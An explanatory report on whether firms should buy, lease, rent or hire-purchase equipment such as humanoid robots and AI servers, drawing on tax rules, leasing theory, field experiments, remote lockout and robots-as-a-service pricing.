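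A second lottery could measure moral hazard. The vendor offers every firm a rental that leaves repairs to the customer. After firms accept, it picks half of them at random and unexpectedly gives them free repairs. Both halves agreed to the same terms, so if the machines with free repairs break down more often, the likely reason is that their users take less care.

Economists have run field experiments on equipment rental and hire purchase, but one with humanoid robots would be hard to run now. If 10% of firms accept one offer and 20% accept another, a test needs about 200 firms per offer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 10% and 15%, it needs nearly 700. Agility's nine customer sites are far too few. A maker of cleaning robots or customer-service software, with thousands of possible customers and a much lower price, could run the test far sooner.

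## Buying the machine or the servers

Buying a Digit instead of renting it takes an extra $195,000 up front and then saves $66,000 a year in fees. Whether that is a good investment depends mostly on how long the robot keeps working:

| Working life | Yearly return on the extra $195,000 (no resale value) |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Under 1% |
| 4 years | 13% |
| 5 years | 21% |

A warehouse that can borrow at 8% makes money on the robot if it lasts four years and loses money if it lasts three. If a resale market let the warehouse sell the robot for $50,000 after three years, the return would be about 12%.

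Digit has nine customer sites so far, so it can't have much of a resale market. A used robot is also worth little without software updates and spare parts, so an owner depends on the manufacturer's survival. Crowe reports that Agility had an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 and used about $100 million in cash. Its merger should raise more than $620 million, enough for six years at that rate of cash use, but Agility plans to build thousands of robots and will probably spend faster. A forklift is a safer purchase because it does a familiar job and dealers will buy it back.

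Owning also suits steady work. If a renter could return the robot in slack months and get it back without paying for deployment again, renting would be cheaper than owning at any site that needs the robot for eight months or less a year.

Thin margins make renting attractive at first but hard to sustain, whereas a firm with a high margin could absorb the vendor's markup for years. At 8% interest, a rented Digit costs about $16,000 a year more than an owned one. For ten robots, the difference is $160,000 a year, or 40% of the example warehouse's profit. At GXO's margin, it would be 86% of profit. Contract warehouses also bid against each other, so a rival that owns its robots can quote a lower price and still make money.

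Ten robots cost $2.2 million with deployment, more than five years of the warehouse's profit, and few banks would lend that much for a machine it has never used. It would make more sense to rent one or two, measure their output for a full year, and buy the rest if they do well.

### The value of waiting

A profitable purchase can still be a mistake if a better, cheaper machine is coming. Suppose a site has six years of work for one robot. Today's model costs $200,000 and saves $45,000 a year after running costs. In three years, a faster model will cost $100,000 and save $60,000 a year.

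| | Buy now | Wait three years |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Savings in years 1 to 3 | $135,000 | $0 |
| Savings in years 4 to 6 | $135,000 | $180,000 |
| Total gain | $70,000 | $80,000 |

Waiting costs the site $135,000 in early savings, but it pays $100,000 less for the robot and saves $45,000 more in the later years. In general, waiting is better when the fall in price plus the improvement in later savings exceeds the savings lost in the meantime. Interest makes waiting more attractive, since the site keeps its money for three more years.

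Halving in three years is roughly the pace William Blair forecasts for humanoids.

Waiting suits sites where the robot barely pays for itself, but a busier site should buy now. If each robot saved twice as much, buying now would gain $340,000 and waiting only $260,000, because the site would miss the larger savings in the first three years.

Waiting also gives a firm time to learn from others. Suppose the $45,000 is an average of two equally likely cases, in which today's robot saves either $75,000 or $15,000 a year. A site that buys now gains $250,000 in the good case and loses $110,000 in the bad one. A site that waits can see how the robot did elsewhere and buy the new model only if the robot did well. That raises the average gain from waiting to $100,000, with no chance of a loss. But if every warehouse waits, there are no results to learn from, which is one reason vendors offer early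 customers special terms.

For the site in the table, renting a robot until the new model comes out would beat both options if three years' rent came to less than $135,000. But the vendor's robot would lose at least $145,000 in value over those three years, because nobody should pay more than $55,000 for it once the new model is out. The vendor can't profitably charge less than that loss unless it has a busier customer to send the robot to next.

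### Tax write-offs

American firms can deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in its first year of use, instead of spreading it over several years. This is now permanent for equipment acquired after January 19, 2025, according to IRS guidance (2026). *Capital allowances*, by the accountancy firm BDO, describes similar rules in Britain. Companies there can deduct the whole cost of new machinery, and the Annual Investment Allowance lets any business deduct up to £1 million a year spent on new or used machinery.

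These rules mostly change the timing of the deduction. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a $200,000 robot cuts a firm's tax by $42,000 whether the firm takes the deduction in one year or over five. At 8% interest, taking the full deduction in the first year is worth a little over $5,000 more than spreading it out, which is less than 3% of the robot's price.

A firm with little taxable profit gets even less. Suppose the example warehouse has a bad year, earns $50,000, and buys the robot just before the year ends. It can use only $50,000 of the deduction, which saves it $10,500. The other $150,000 becomes a loss it can carry forward, but in the United States such a loss can offset only 80% of a later year's taxable income. If profit stays at $50,000, the warehouse will need four more years to use up the loss, so the immediate write-off takes as long as an ordinary five-year one. A restaurant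 that makes no profit saves no tax until it becomes profitable.

Australia has tried to fix this by pairing its write-off with refunds. The Dynamic Business article *What does the Budget mean for your business?* reports that, under the government's latest budget, small businesses can immediately deduct items that cost less than A$20,000, and companies can set a new loss against tax they have already paid. In the budget's own example, a restaurant buys A$65,000 of equipment, makes a tax loss of A$15,000 as a result, and gets back A$3,750 of the previous year's tax. The refund only helps a restaurant that paid tax the year before, and a humanoid robot costs far too much to qualify for the write-off.

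When a firm rents a machine, the tax deduction for it normally goes to the owner. Agility is losing money, so it can't make much use of the deduction either. A profitable leasing company could, and might pass on some of the benefit as lower rent. The benefit is smaller in Britain because the first-year deduction on equipment bought for leasing is only 50% from January 2027, up from 40%, according to BDO.

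### How a British tax break affected cloud and AI use

A tax break for equipment may also lead firms to buy it when paying by use would suit them better. DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues (2024), in *Do Capital Incentives Distort Technology Diffusion?*, looked for this effect in the early years of Britain's Annual Investment Allowance, introduced in 2008. The allowance covered servers and software that firms bought, but not cloud computing fees, which firms pay to rent computing power and software over the internet.

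The allowance was capped, initially at £50,000 a year, and successive governments raised and lowered the cap. Only firms investing less than the cap got extra tax relief for buying another server. Because firms could change their spending in response, the economists sorted them by their average investment in 2005 and 2006, before the government announced the policy. A firm that had averaged £75,000 counted as unaffected while the cap was £50,000, and as affected once it rose to £100,000. The economists then compared how the two groups changed after 2007.

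| Outcome | Period | Estimated effect on affected firms |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computer hardware | 2007–2013 | 41% higher |
| Use of any cloud service | 2007–2013 | 16.5 percentage points lower |
| Use of AI | 2007–2019 | 2.7 percentage points lower |

The effects were larger for firms with fewer than 50 employees, at about 37 points for cloud and 4.5 for AI.

The evidence that the allowance raised investment is strong. Total investment in the two groups moved in parallel before the policy, and affected firms didn't spend more on land and buildings, which the allowance excluded.

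The cloud and AI results are less certain. The economists assumed that no firm used either in 2007, so they had no earlier trend to check, and the estimate is in effect the gap in later adoption between firms that used to invest little and firms that used to invest a lot, adjusted for size, age and ownership. Firms that invest little may be slow to adopt anything new. When the economists allowed cloud use to grow at different rates in firms of different sizes, the effect fell to 9 points. But affected firms were about as likely as the rest to use cloud office software, and the gap for cloud email was too small to be conclusive. The clear gaps were in storage, databases and customer-management software. A general reluctance to try new things wouldn't produce that pattern, so some of the cloud effect is probably real.

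The AI estimate is less reliable, because the sample contained only about 30 firms that used AI. It is also a poor guide to the present, because using AI in 2019 usually meant building a system on the firm's own data, which takes a lot of storage and computing. A business can now open a chatbot account without either.

*Capital incentive policies in the age of cloud computing*, a companion paper that adds German firms, also concludes that firms treat buying equipment and paying for digital services as substitutes. It is more debatable whether the tax break counts as a distortion, because firms could already deduct cloud fees in full in the year they paid them, so the allowance arguably removed a disadvantage of owning.

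### Running AI models on owned servers

The software equivalent of buying a robot is buying a server and running an open-weight model on it. Anyone can download the trained model, so a business can run it without paying for each token. These models are good enough for many routine jobs. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes the head of DevRev, a customer support software company, who reports getting "almost the same accuracy and precision" from them on business tasks as from the most advanced models.

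But a business doesn't need its own server to use one. Many hosting companies run the same models and charge per token, so the useful comparison is between the server and a host's price:

> Break-even tokens per month = monthly cost of server and staff ÷ host's price per token

*How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham, 2026) provides most of the figures here for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A server that can run the model costs $550,000. Financed with a three-year loan at 8%, the server costs about $23,000 a month, including data center space, power and internet. Wickham calls the analysis crude, and it leaves out staff. If the server takes up half the time of an engineer who costs $180,000 a year, the total rises to about $30,500 a month.

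Wickham lists 21 hosts that sell Kimi K3. The prices below are averages for coding agents, which mostly reread text the model has already processed. Hosts charge for that text at a steep discount.

| Host's price per million tokens | Break-even volume per month | Share of the server's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| $0.59 (cheapest) | 52 billion | 42% |
| $1.13 (six hosts) | 27 billion | 22% |
| $1.81 (most expensive) | 17 billion | 14% |

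At $1.13, leaving out the engineer would lower the break-even to about 20 billion tokens.

The 22% share assumes that work arrives day and night. A business that uses the server for one shift a day, five days a week, would have to run it at more than 90% of capacity during those hours. The mix of tokens and their average price vary with the kind of work, so the monthly bill is a simpler test. The server pays for itself only if the business would otherwise spend more than $30,500 a month on tokens. At 10 cents per attempt to answer a customer's question, the example warehouse would need to make about 305,000 attempts a month, or 10,000 a day, to reach that amount. If it made 5,000 a month, its token bill would be $500.

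Smaller models need much cheaper hardware. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, calculated that a $2,000 graphics card running a small model could pay for itself within three months. They assumed the card would run at full capacity for eight hours a day, 20 days a month, and left out staff and maintenance costs. At that rate, the best of their small models would process about 127 million tokens a month, but they expect a small business to use fewer than 10 million. At their 2025 price for GPT-5, 10 million tokens would cost about $71 a month, so the card would take more than two years to pay for itself. One hour of the engineer's time each month would cost $90, more than the $71 for tokens.

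A server owner can download better open-weight models as they come out, but also takes the risk that they will compare poorly with closed models, which only their developers and approved partners can run. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) finds that by the end of October 2026, an open-weight model was the best choice at only 3% of the price levels it examined, down from 41% in June. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September, is more favorable to open-weight models. It finds that the cheapest suitable one completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, though not at every level of ability. The two reports use different measures, but a four-month swing as large as the one Village found is a good reason to hesitate over a three-year loan.

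The resale value of the chips is uncertain too. Ornn, which sells data on chip rental prices, estimates that renting an Nvidia B300 for five years costs 54% as much per hour as renting it for a month. Some of that discount is for the longer commitment, but it also suggests that the market expects newer chips to lose much of their value. Yet rents for the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, rose 20% in the six months to September 2026. Wickham guesses that the $550,000 server might sell for $150,000 after three years, which would lower the break-even at $1.13 from 27 billion tokens a month to about 23 billion.

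## Leasing and renting equipment

Leasing companies often advertise that a lease saves the customer's cash, which finance textbooks have traditionally called a fallacy. A bus company that leases a $100,000 bus keeps $100,000 in the bank, but it would have the same balance if it bought the bus and borrowed $100,000 against it.

That argument holds only if a bank will lend the machine's full price. *Leasing, Ability to Repossess, and Debt Capacity* (Eisfeldt and Rampini, 2009) explains why a bank may lend less and why a leasing company can finance more of the same machine.

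### Why a lessor can offer more credit than a bank

In the United States, a company that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy can keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. During that time, lenders can't seize the machines that secure their loans, and the company can usually go on using them. But if a machine is leased, the company must either catch up on missed payments and keep paying the rent, or return the machine.

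How easily a financier can recover a machine matters even for companies that never go bankrupt. A borrower who knows that the bank would struggle to take the machine can bargain for lower repayments, so the bank lends less. A lessor can recover its machine more easily, so it can safely provide more financing.

The disadvantage is that people tend to take less care of a machine they don't own. Eisfeldt and Rampini therefore assume that a leased machine loses value faster, which raises the rent. In their numerical example, an owned machine loses 10% of its value over the period and a leased one loses 15%. A lender who has to seize the machine recovers only 90% of what it is then worth, while a lessor recovers all of it. The interest rate for the period is 16.5%. For a machine that costs $100,000, those assumptions give:

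| | Buying with a loan | Leasing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's value at the end | $90,000 | $85,000 |
| Amount the lender or lessor can recover | $81,000 | $85,000 |
| Amount it can finance now (the line above ÷ 1.165) | $69,530 | $72,960 |
| Cash the firm needs now | $30,470 | $27,040 |
| What the firm has left at the end | $9,000 if the business succeeds, nothing if it fails | Nothing |

In the example, leasing takes $3,430 less cash at the start than buying. The business succeeds half the time, so a buyer who puts in the extra $3,430 gets back $4,500 on average, a return of 31%. A firm with money to spare could earn only 16.5% by lending it out, so it buys. A firm leases if it is so short of cash that it could earn more than 31% by spending the money elsewhere in the business. Firms between those extremes lease some machines and buy others.

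The lessor's advantage depends on the terms of the contract. An American bankruptcy court will treat a lease as a loan if the customer can't cancel it and either must become the owner or can buy the machine at the end for a token sum. A vendor that offers a robot on such terms gives up the stronger claim that made leasing attractive. In Britain, where lenders can seize collateral more easily, leasing probably has less of an advantage.

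A lender's willingness to finance a robot also depends on what the machine is worth once recovered. A bank that repossessed one of Agility's Digit robots would have trouble selling it, even if the law let the bank repossess it quickly. Agility could recondition the robot and send it to another customer, so it can afford to finance a robot that a bank would turn down. This is one reason for vendors to offer bundled robot contracts themselves instead of leaving the financing to banks.

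### Whether firms short of money lease more

Eisfeldt and Rampini tested their theory on nearly 38,000 firms in the 1992 American census of manufacturers. They calculated how much of each firm's yearly cost of capital (rent, interest and depreciation) was rent, and sorted the firms by the value of their assets.

| Rent as a share of the yearly cost | Smallest tenth of firms | Largest tenth |
|---|---|---|
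| Buildings and equipment together | 46.6% | 10.7% |
| Buildings | 74.8% | 23.3% |
| Equipment | 20.7% | 5.9% |

The equipment figures are the most relevant to a firm choosing a robot. Small firms relied on renting equipment about three and a half times as much as large firms did, but they still owned most of their equipment.

Size is only a rough guide to whether a firm is short of money, since a small firm may rent a machine because it can't keep one busy. The economists therefore also looked at about 1,600 listed companies. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, those that paid low dividends or generated little cash leased more. Differences in tax rates explained little. The pattern was weaker for equipment alone, where the link with cash flow was usually too small to distinguish from chance. Companies with a history of unusually bad years leased more equipment, which fits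 the theory, but they might also want machines they can return.

European surveys seem to show a different pattern. *Does the Master's Eye Fatten the Cattle?* (Menichini and Romano, 2018) cites one in which 42.5% of small and medium-sized firms used leasing in 2013, with the very smallest firms using it less. In a later version of this research, *Secured lending versus leasing* (2025), the same economists note that a lease can cover the whole price of a machine without other collateral, and they call it a puzzle that small firms don't lease significantly more than large ones.

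Part of the puzzle may come from how the surveys count leasing. A company with 300 machines is more likely to lease at least one than a company with three, even if it leases a much smaller share of its machines.

Menichini and Romano offer another explanation, based on who maintains the machine. An owner who is deep in debt and expects to lose the machine to the bank has little reason to maintain it. The bank expects that a machine it repossesses will be worn out, so it lends less. A lease that includes maintenance solves this problem, because the lessor owns the machine and has a strong incentive to look after it. But a customer who doesn't pay for repairs has less reason to use the machine carefully, so the lessor has to pay for inspections and recover the cost through the rent.

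In their model, the wealthiest firms buy all their machines. Firms with less money buy some and lease the rest, which keeps their debts low enough that they still maintain what they own. The poorest firms either buy or lease, depending on their prospects. Leased machines need inspections only when demand is high and they are used heavily. A poor firm with weak prospects will seldom be that busy, so it can lease cheaply. A poor firm with good prospects would face a high rent, so it buys, even though it won't maintain the machine if the business fails. Leasing can therefore become less common again among the firms with the least money.

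This result is theoretical, but there is evidence for the carelessness it depends on. Menichini and Romano cite a 2010 study by Schneider that compared New York taxi drivers who leased their cabs long term with those who owned them. Weaker incentives to take care explained a considerable share of the lessees' accidents, driving violations and failed inspections.

Connected robots could make inspections much cheaper because they can record every collision and overload. If the cost of inspections keeps small firms from leasing, they would probably lease robots more readily than forklifts. A lessor that leases both could check this in its own records.

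### Sharing a machine in Uganda

A business that needs a machine for only a few hours a week has a reason to rent even if it could borrow the money to buy one. Bassi, Muoio and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Scale Collectively*, surveyed 1,115 owners of mostly small manufacturing firms in Uganda and found a busy rental market among carpenters. A thickness planer, which shaves boards to an even thickness, costs about $4,000, or 18 times a carpentry firm's average monthly profit. Fewer than 10% of the firms that make doors own one, but about half rent one.

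Most of these rentals are between neighbors. The average carpentry firm has 26 others within 500 meters, and the average owner of a machine uses it for about 24 hours a week and rents it out for another 11. Grain millers and metalworkers rent far fewer machines. A typical milling machine already runs about 45 hours a week, which leaves little time to rent it out, and metalworking machines are cheap enough for most firms to buy.

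Sharing machines has drawbacks, such as carrying wood to the machine and waiting for a turn. Bassi and colleagues estimate that these are equivalent to adding about 40% to the rent, based on how much less renters use the machines than owners do. Using an economic model, they estimate that a rental market without these drawbacks would raise output by 17.5% compared with no renting, and that the real market achieves more than half of the possible gains. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, since the survey didn't compare similar towns with and without rental.

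The same approach could almost work for the example warehouse. An owned Digit would cost it $40 an hour on one shift. If the warehouse rented the robot to a neighbor with a night shift and paid for a second deployment, the cost would fall to $21 an hour. Adding 40% for moving the robot and arranging its use would bring the neighbor's cost to about $29, just below the $30 cost of a worker. But two warehouses couldn't share the robot if both ran only a day shift, and they would both need it at the same time if both added shifts before Christmas.

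### Rental vouchers for Indian farmers

Small farms have a similar problem. In *Mechanizing Agriculture*, a study by Caunedo and Kala (2021) in the Indian state of Karnataka, the average farmer cultivated 3.3 acres and used machines for about six hours a season. According to the study, renting them for that long cost about 4.6% of the purchase price. At that rate, a farmer who bought the equipment would need about 22 seasons to recover the price in saved rent, and longer in practice because the rent includes fuel and a driver.

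The economists ran a randomized trial with about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages. They worked with a company whose equipment-hiring centers send a tractor, its attachments and a driver to farmers who order by phone. Each farmer received a scratch card. Farmers whose cards had no prize were the control group. A second group got a voucher worth 2,100 rupees if they had less than four acres and 3,500 rupees if they had more, enough for two or three hours of machine time. A third group got half the value as a voucher and half in cash. Every farmer also received the nearest center's price list and phone number, so that only the subsidy differed.

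In the control group, 11% of farmers rented from a center during the season. Winning a voucher raised that share by 30 percentage points. Some of those farmers would otherwise have rented from a neighbor, so total machine use is a better measure. It rose by about 1.4 hours per acre.

Farmers needed less labor as a result:

| Days of work per acre, whole season | Control group | Effect of a voucher |
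|---|---|---|
| Men in the family | 14.5 | 2.3 fewer |
| Women in the family | 9.0 | 1.5 fewer |
| Hired men | 27.8 | No clear change |
| Hired women | 38.0 | 4.4 fewer |

Farmers used the machines to prepare the land, but most of the labor savings came later in the season. Caunedo and Kala explain that deep tilling leaves fewer weeds, and women do most of the weeding. Straighter rows also make it easier to supervise hired workers, which men in the family usually do. A warehouse that counts only the hours a robot replaces directly could miss similar indirect savings, as well as any new work the robot creates. The trial's estimates of farm revenue were too imprecise to show whether revenue rose.

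Farmers who received half the subsidy in cash and the rest as a voucher were 6 percentage points less likely to rent from a hiring center than farmers with a full voucher, but their total machine use wasn't detectably lower. This suggests that a smaller voucher with some cash can work about as well as a full one. No group received only cash, so the trial didn't test whether cash alone would have had the same effect.

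The trial provides good evidence that cheaper rental leads farmers to use machines more and workers less. It provides much weaker evidence on whether offering rental increases adoption, because rental was already common. More than 92% of the control group rented some equipment during the study, from a center or a neighbor. Farmers who hadn't rented before the trial were also no more likely to use a voucher than those who had. To measure the effect of rental itself, researchers would have to find villages where farmers can only buy machines, then introduce rental in some but not others.

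The vouchers also lowered the price but did not change when farmers paid, so they addressed running cost more than lack of cash. Farmers who used them spent most of the subsidy and added no money of their own. A vendor that offered similar discounts would have to recover the money elsewhere, and its customers might stop renting the extra hours when the discounts ended.

### Hire purchase in Pakistan

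Under hire purchase, the customer rents a machine while buying it in installments. *Asset-based microfinance for microenterprises* (Bari, Malik and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 757 very small businesses in and around Lahore. All the owners had repaid at least one loan from Akhuwat, a large nonprofit lender, had reached its usual loan limit of about $475, and wanted to buy equipment.

The economists randomly assigned 254 businesses to a control group, which could borrow up to $475 in cash, interest-free, for 18 months. The other 503 could instead get a machine worth up to $1,900. The owner chose the machine and paid 10% of the price, and Akhuwat paid the rest. Each month the owner bought part of Akhuwat's share and paid rent on what Akhuwat still owned.

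For a $1,000 machine, the business owner paid $50 in the first month to buy another 5% of the machine, plus $9 in rent. The rent then fell by 50 cents a month as the owner's share grew, and came to $85.50 in total over 18 months. The economists offered 246 of the businesses a more flexible version, in which the owner had to buy only 2.5% a month but could buy more. An owner who missed a payment had a month to catch up. After that, Akhuwat could take the machine, sell it and divide the money according to how much each side owned.

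More than half of the businesses accepted, and the most popular purchases were rickshaws and sewing machines. Over the next two years, businesses that had received the offer, including those that turned it down, had 40% more in business assets than the control group and earned about 11% more profit, or $27 a month. Their owners were also 9 percentage points more likely to still be running a business. The two versions of the contract had similar effects on average.

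Fewer than 4% of customers defaulted, and Akhuwat had little trouble recovering the machines. This fits Eisfeldt and Rampini's argument that a financier can provide more financing when it owns the machine. But the trial didn't isolate the effect of ownership, because the control group's loan was also much smaller. A fairer test would compare hire purchase with an ordinary loan of $1,900, which few lenders would want to make. The customers were also unusually low-risk borrowers, since all had a record of repaying.

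The extra monthly profit was probably too small to cover the payments. The average machine cost $1,517, so the monthly payment under the standard contract fell from about $90 to about $77. If the offer had no effect on owners who turned it down, those who accepted earned about $48 a month more. Assuming they reported profit before subtracting these payments, they had to cover the remaining $30 to $40 a month from other income. The minimum payment under the flexible contract started at about $52, much closer to the extra profit, although most customers paid more than the minimum.

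A low-margin business would struggle to afford such a short contract. A Digit working two full shifts saves about $7,000 a month in labor after the cost of its service plan. Repaying the $220,000 for the robot and its deployment would take more than $12,000 a month over 18 months, even without interest, but about $4,500 a month over five years at 8% interest. However, a lender may be reluctant to lend for five years when nobody knows whether the robot will last that long.

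American lenders would also get less legal protection from this kind of contract than from a true lease. A bankruptcy court would probably treat the contract as a loan if the customer had to buy the whole machine and couldn't cancel.

### Switching the machine off

Repossessing a machine costs money, and a used one may not sell for much. A lender can instead use remote lockout, which switches the machine off over a network when the customer misses a payment and back on when the customer pays.

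Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024), in *Digital Collateral*, tested lockout in Uganda on loans for school fees, with a home solar power system as security. Lockout reduced the share of borrowers who defaulted by 19 percentage points and raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points. Lockout can therefore secure a loan for something other than the equipment itself. Its effectiveness depends on how much the borrower would miss the equipment, even if the lender could sell it for very little.

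Lockout therefore suits robots, which may have little resale value but can be worth a lot to a busy site. Many robots are already connected to their maker's software, so adding lockout should cost little. A vendor that can rely on lockout may serve a small restaurant or farm with no credit history and ask for a smaller deposit.

Lockout is a strong threat only when the machine saves more than it costs. If the example warehouse ran two full shifts, a rented Digit would save $10,000 of labor a month for a fee of $8,500, so the warehouse would have good reason to keep paying. On one shift, the robot would save only $5,000, and the warehouse would be better off without it once it had hired someone to do the work. Switching off the robot would then do little to make the warehouse pay, so the vendor would have to rely on a deposit, a minimum commitment, or lease clauses that require payment even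 when the machine has failed.

Stopping a robot when a customer misses payments works better on customers who are unwilling to pay than on those who can't. A warehouse that is temporarily short of cash needs the robot to fill orders and earn the money it owes. If the robot stops, the warehouse may lose a client, which makes repayment less likely. The vendor could reduce this risk by letting the robot run for fewer hours a day until the customer catches up on payments.

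Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts* describes a solar customer named Harima who felt ashamed when a lockout left her home dark. She had understood and accepted the terms, and her provider gave her extra time to pay, but only a few days. Lockouts are also used in rich countries. Sun-Connect reports that 70% of Americans with subprime car loans, which go to people with weak credit, have a similar device in their cars.

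A business can negotiate better terms than Harima could, and should do so before it installs the robot. The contract should specify how much notice the vendor must give before switching off the robot, and what happens if the vendor does so by mistake or during a billing dispute. A care home that uses a machine to lift residents also needs the contract to forbid any shutoff until staff have another safe way to move them.

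## Robots as a service

A robots-as-a-service (RaaS) fee is harder to judge than the rent on an ordinary lease because it covers the robot, the service, and the right to return the robot.

### From the site visit to the first payment

Formic, a Chicago company, rents robots to more than 120 small and medium-sized American factories. It helps each customer choose which job to automate, then installs and maintains the equipment for an hourly or monthly rate. Formic's chief executive, Saman Farid, says in FreightWaves' *Formic democratizing rental robotics amid industry growth concerns* that customers start paying only when the robot reaches an agreed pace, such as five boxes a minute.

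That rule makes the site assessment more trustworthy. Formic earns nothing for installing a robot that never reaches its target, so it has good reason to turn down an unsuitable site. Agility has less to lose because it charges $25,000 to deploy a rented Digit. The venture investor Dynamo estimates that delivering and installing one costs Agility roughly $15,000, which the fee would cover even if the robot never did any useful work.

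Agility Robotics offers "specific clauses surrounding performance milestones", according to its *Agility Engagement Program*. A customer should find out whether a missed milestone delays the monthly fee, reduces it, or only lets the customer leave.

The customer still takes some risk, although Farid says there "really is no risk on the customer side". Its staff spend time on the project, and a robot that packs five boxes a minute during the test may slow down when the factory changes the box. The target protects the customer for longer if it applies every month, not only during the test.

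Many service contracts also promise a level of uptime, the share of time that the equipment is ready to work. How the vendor measures it can matter more than the percentage. If uptime is measured over all 720 hours of a 30-day month, a promise of 95% allows 36 hours of breakdowns, which could stop work at a one-shift site for four and a half working days. If it is measured over the site's roughly 160 working hours, the same promise allows only eight hours. A robot can also be ready all day and still be slow, so the contract needs a target for output as well.

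GXO, a contract logistics company, is holding trials before it commits to a fleet. In November 2026 it signed an agreement with Apptronik, the American maker of the Apollo humanoid robot. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes trials from 2027 in picking, packing, sorting and moving totes. The companies will judge each use separately against joint targets for productivity, safety and operations. If the robots meet the targets, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 over four years under a RaaS model, beginning in North America in late 2027.

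This plan is attractive to GXO because it is not an order. GXO also has an alternative, since it already rents Digit. It piloted the robot in late 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement in June 2024, MoveTheNeedle.news reports. A small warehouse doesn't have GXO's bargaining power, but it could ask for the same arrangement with a single robot.

### The monthly or hourly rate

RobCo, a Munich robot maker, bases its fee on the cost of a worker. Its chief executive, Roman Hölzl, said in *The RaaS Blueprint* (Oitzman, 2026) that customers pay roughly the cost of one worker on one shift, from a couple of thousand dollars to $10,000 a month.

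A warehouse worker who costs $30 an hour costs about $5,000 a month. A one-shift site that paid the same for a robot working at the same pace would save nothing, though it might still want the robot if it couldn't fill the job. A two-shift site would save $5,000 a month, provided the fee stayed the same. Hölzl describes the fee both as the cost of "a single worker, single shift" and as a worker's cost "per month per shift". If the second description means that the fee doubles with a second shift, the saving disappears, so a customer should clarify this before signing. Digit's $8,500 a month would pay for 1.7 such workers on one shift.

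An hourly rate may be less risky for a site with little work, unless the contract sets a high minimum number of hours. *Robot Rental Comes of Age* (Weber, 2018) describes the terms of Hirebotics, an early American provider. Hirebotics charged $15 to $20 an hour, billed to the second, and only for time the robot spent making or handling parts. But it required at least 80 hours a week, which is two full shifts. A factory with one shift would have used 40 hours and paid for 80, so its real price would have been $30 to $40 per hour used.

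### The price of the bundle

A customer that rents Agility's Digit robot as a service pays $195,000 less upfront than a buyer but $5,500 more each month. The higher monthly payments cancel out the upfront savings after about 35 months, so renting costs less only if the customer needs the robot for less time than that.

Over 60 months, the renter pays an extra $330,000 to avoid that $195,000. If the robot is worth nothing at the end, this is like taking out a loan at the monthly interest rate *r* that solves:

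> $195,000 = $5,500 × (1 − (1 + r)^−60) ÷ r

The implied rate is 1.92% a month, or about 23% a year. The 21% return given earlier for a buyer whose robot lasts five years comes from the same calculation with yearly payments. Any resale value would make renting look even more expensive. At $30,000, the implied rate rises to about 25%.

Few businesses with good credit would accept a loan at 23%, but the fee covers more than interest. A five-year loan of $195,000 at 8% would cost about $3,950 a month. The remaining $1,550 or so of the monthly fee pays for flexibility, any upgrades, protection against failure, and Agility's profit on them.

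### What the customer gets for it

The protection is worth most to a customer that may want to stop using the robot early. If the robot turns out to be useless after a year and can't be resold, a buyer has spent $256,000, or 64% of the example warehouse's yearly profit. A renter who can leave then has spent $127,000, or 32%.

At 8% interest, renting for the full five years costs about $76,000 more than buying, in today's money. Renting and giving up after one year costs about $132,000 less than buying and giving up then. Renting is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of giving up after a year is above about 37%. A warehouse with a thin margin might reasonably rent even if the chance is lower, because it could struggle to survive the larger loss from a failed purchase.

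These figures depend on the renter being able to leave after a year. With a three-year minimum term, the renter would owe $331,000 in total, $75,000 more than the buyer who gave up. A long minimum term can thus make renting riskier than buying. The $300 million order for Digit runs for three years, just past the break-even month, so the customer will pay about as much as a buyer would have by then but won't own the robots. It can, however, replace them with better ones when the term ends.

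Some suppliers offer shorter commitments. According to Weber, in 2018 the leasing company Orix offered an ABB robot for six months, renewable for 24 or 36 months. An Irish supplier rented robots with an option to buy at a price agreed in advance. That option suits a business that doubts whether a robot will work but expects to keep one that does, since it can try the robot before buying it and then stop paying rent.

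Agility's program also advertises the flexibility to add robots for busy periods. At the list price, a Digit for a three-month peak would cost $25,500 in rent and $25,000 for deployment. If it worked two full shifts a day, or about 1,000 hours over the three months, it would cost about $50 an hour. Without the deployment fee, it would cost about $25 an hour, less than a worker who costs $30 an hour. A seasonal business should therefore negotiate the deployment fee for extra robots before the rent.

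Upgrades are harder to value because an upgrade can be a software update or a new machine. A manager at Tenere, a manufacturer in Wisconsin, told Weber that robots the company bought would quickly become outdated, and that renting let it keep up. But a vendor that replaces a robot before it wears out has to find another customer for the old one. The customer may have to sign up for another term to get new hardware unless the contract promises it at the same fee.

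### Who rents robots

RaaS is growing from a small base. The research firm IDTechEx estimated from interviews with companies that RaaS brought in 6% to 8% of revenue from mobile robots in logistics (Robotics & Automation News, 2022). In 2024 the number of professional service robots on RaaS contracts grew by 31% to more than 24,500, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). Professional service robots include those that carry goods or clean floors for businesses. Suppliers sold more than 199,000 professional service robots that year alone.

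The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that robots as a service (RaaS) is the dominant business model for transport and logistics robots in the United States, although outright sales still lead worldwide. It gives no percentage for either claim. The federation represents the robot industry, and its figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year.

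A widely read survey of warehouses seems to agree. The trade publication Supply Chain Dive reports that 64% of companies in the 2024 edition said they were using RaaS or software as a service, up from 46% two years earlier. But the survey itself, by Peerless Research Group (2024), asked companies which way of paying they preferred:

| Preferred way of paying | Companies planning to use robots | Companies already using robots |
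|---|---|---|
| Buy everything | 28% | 50% |
| Buy the robot, subscribe to its software | 36% | 33% |
| RaaS | 28% | 4% |
| Other | 8% | 13% |

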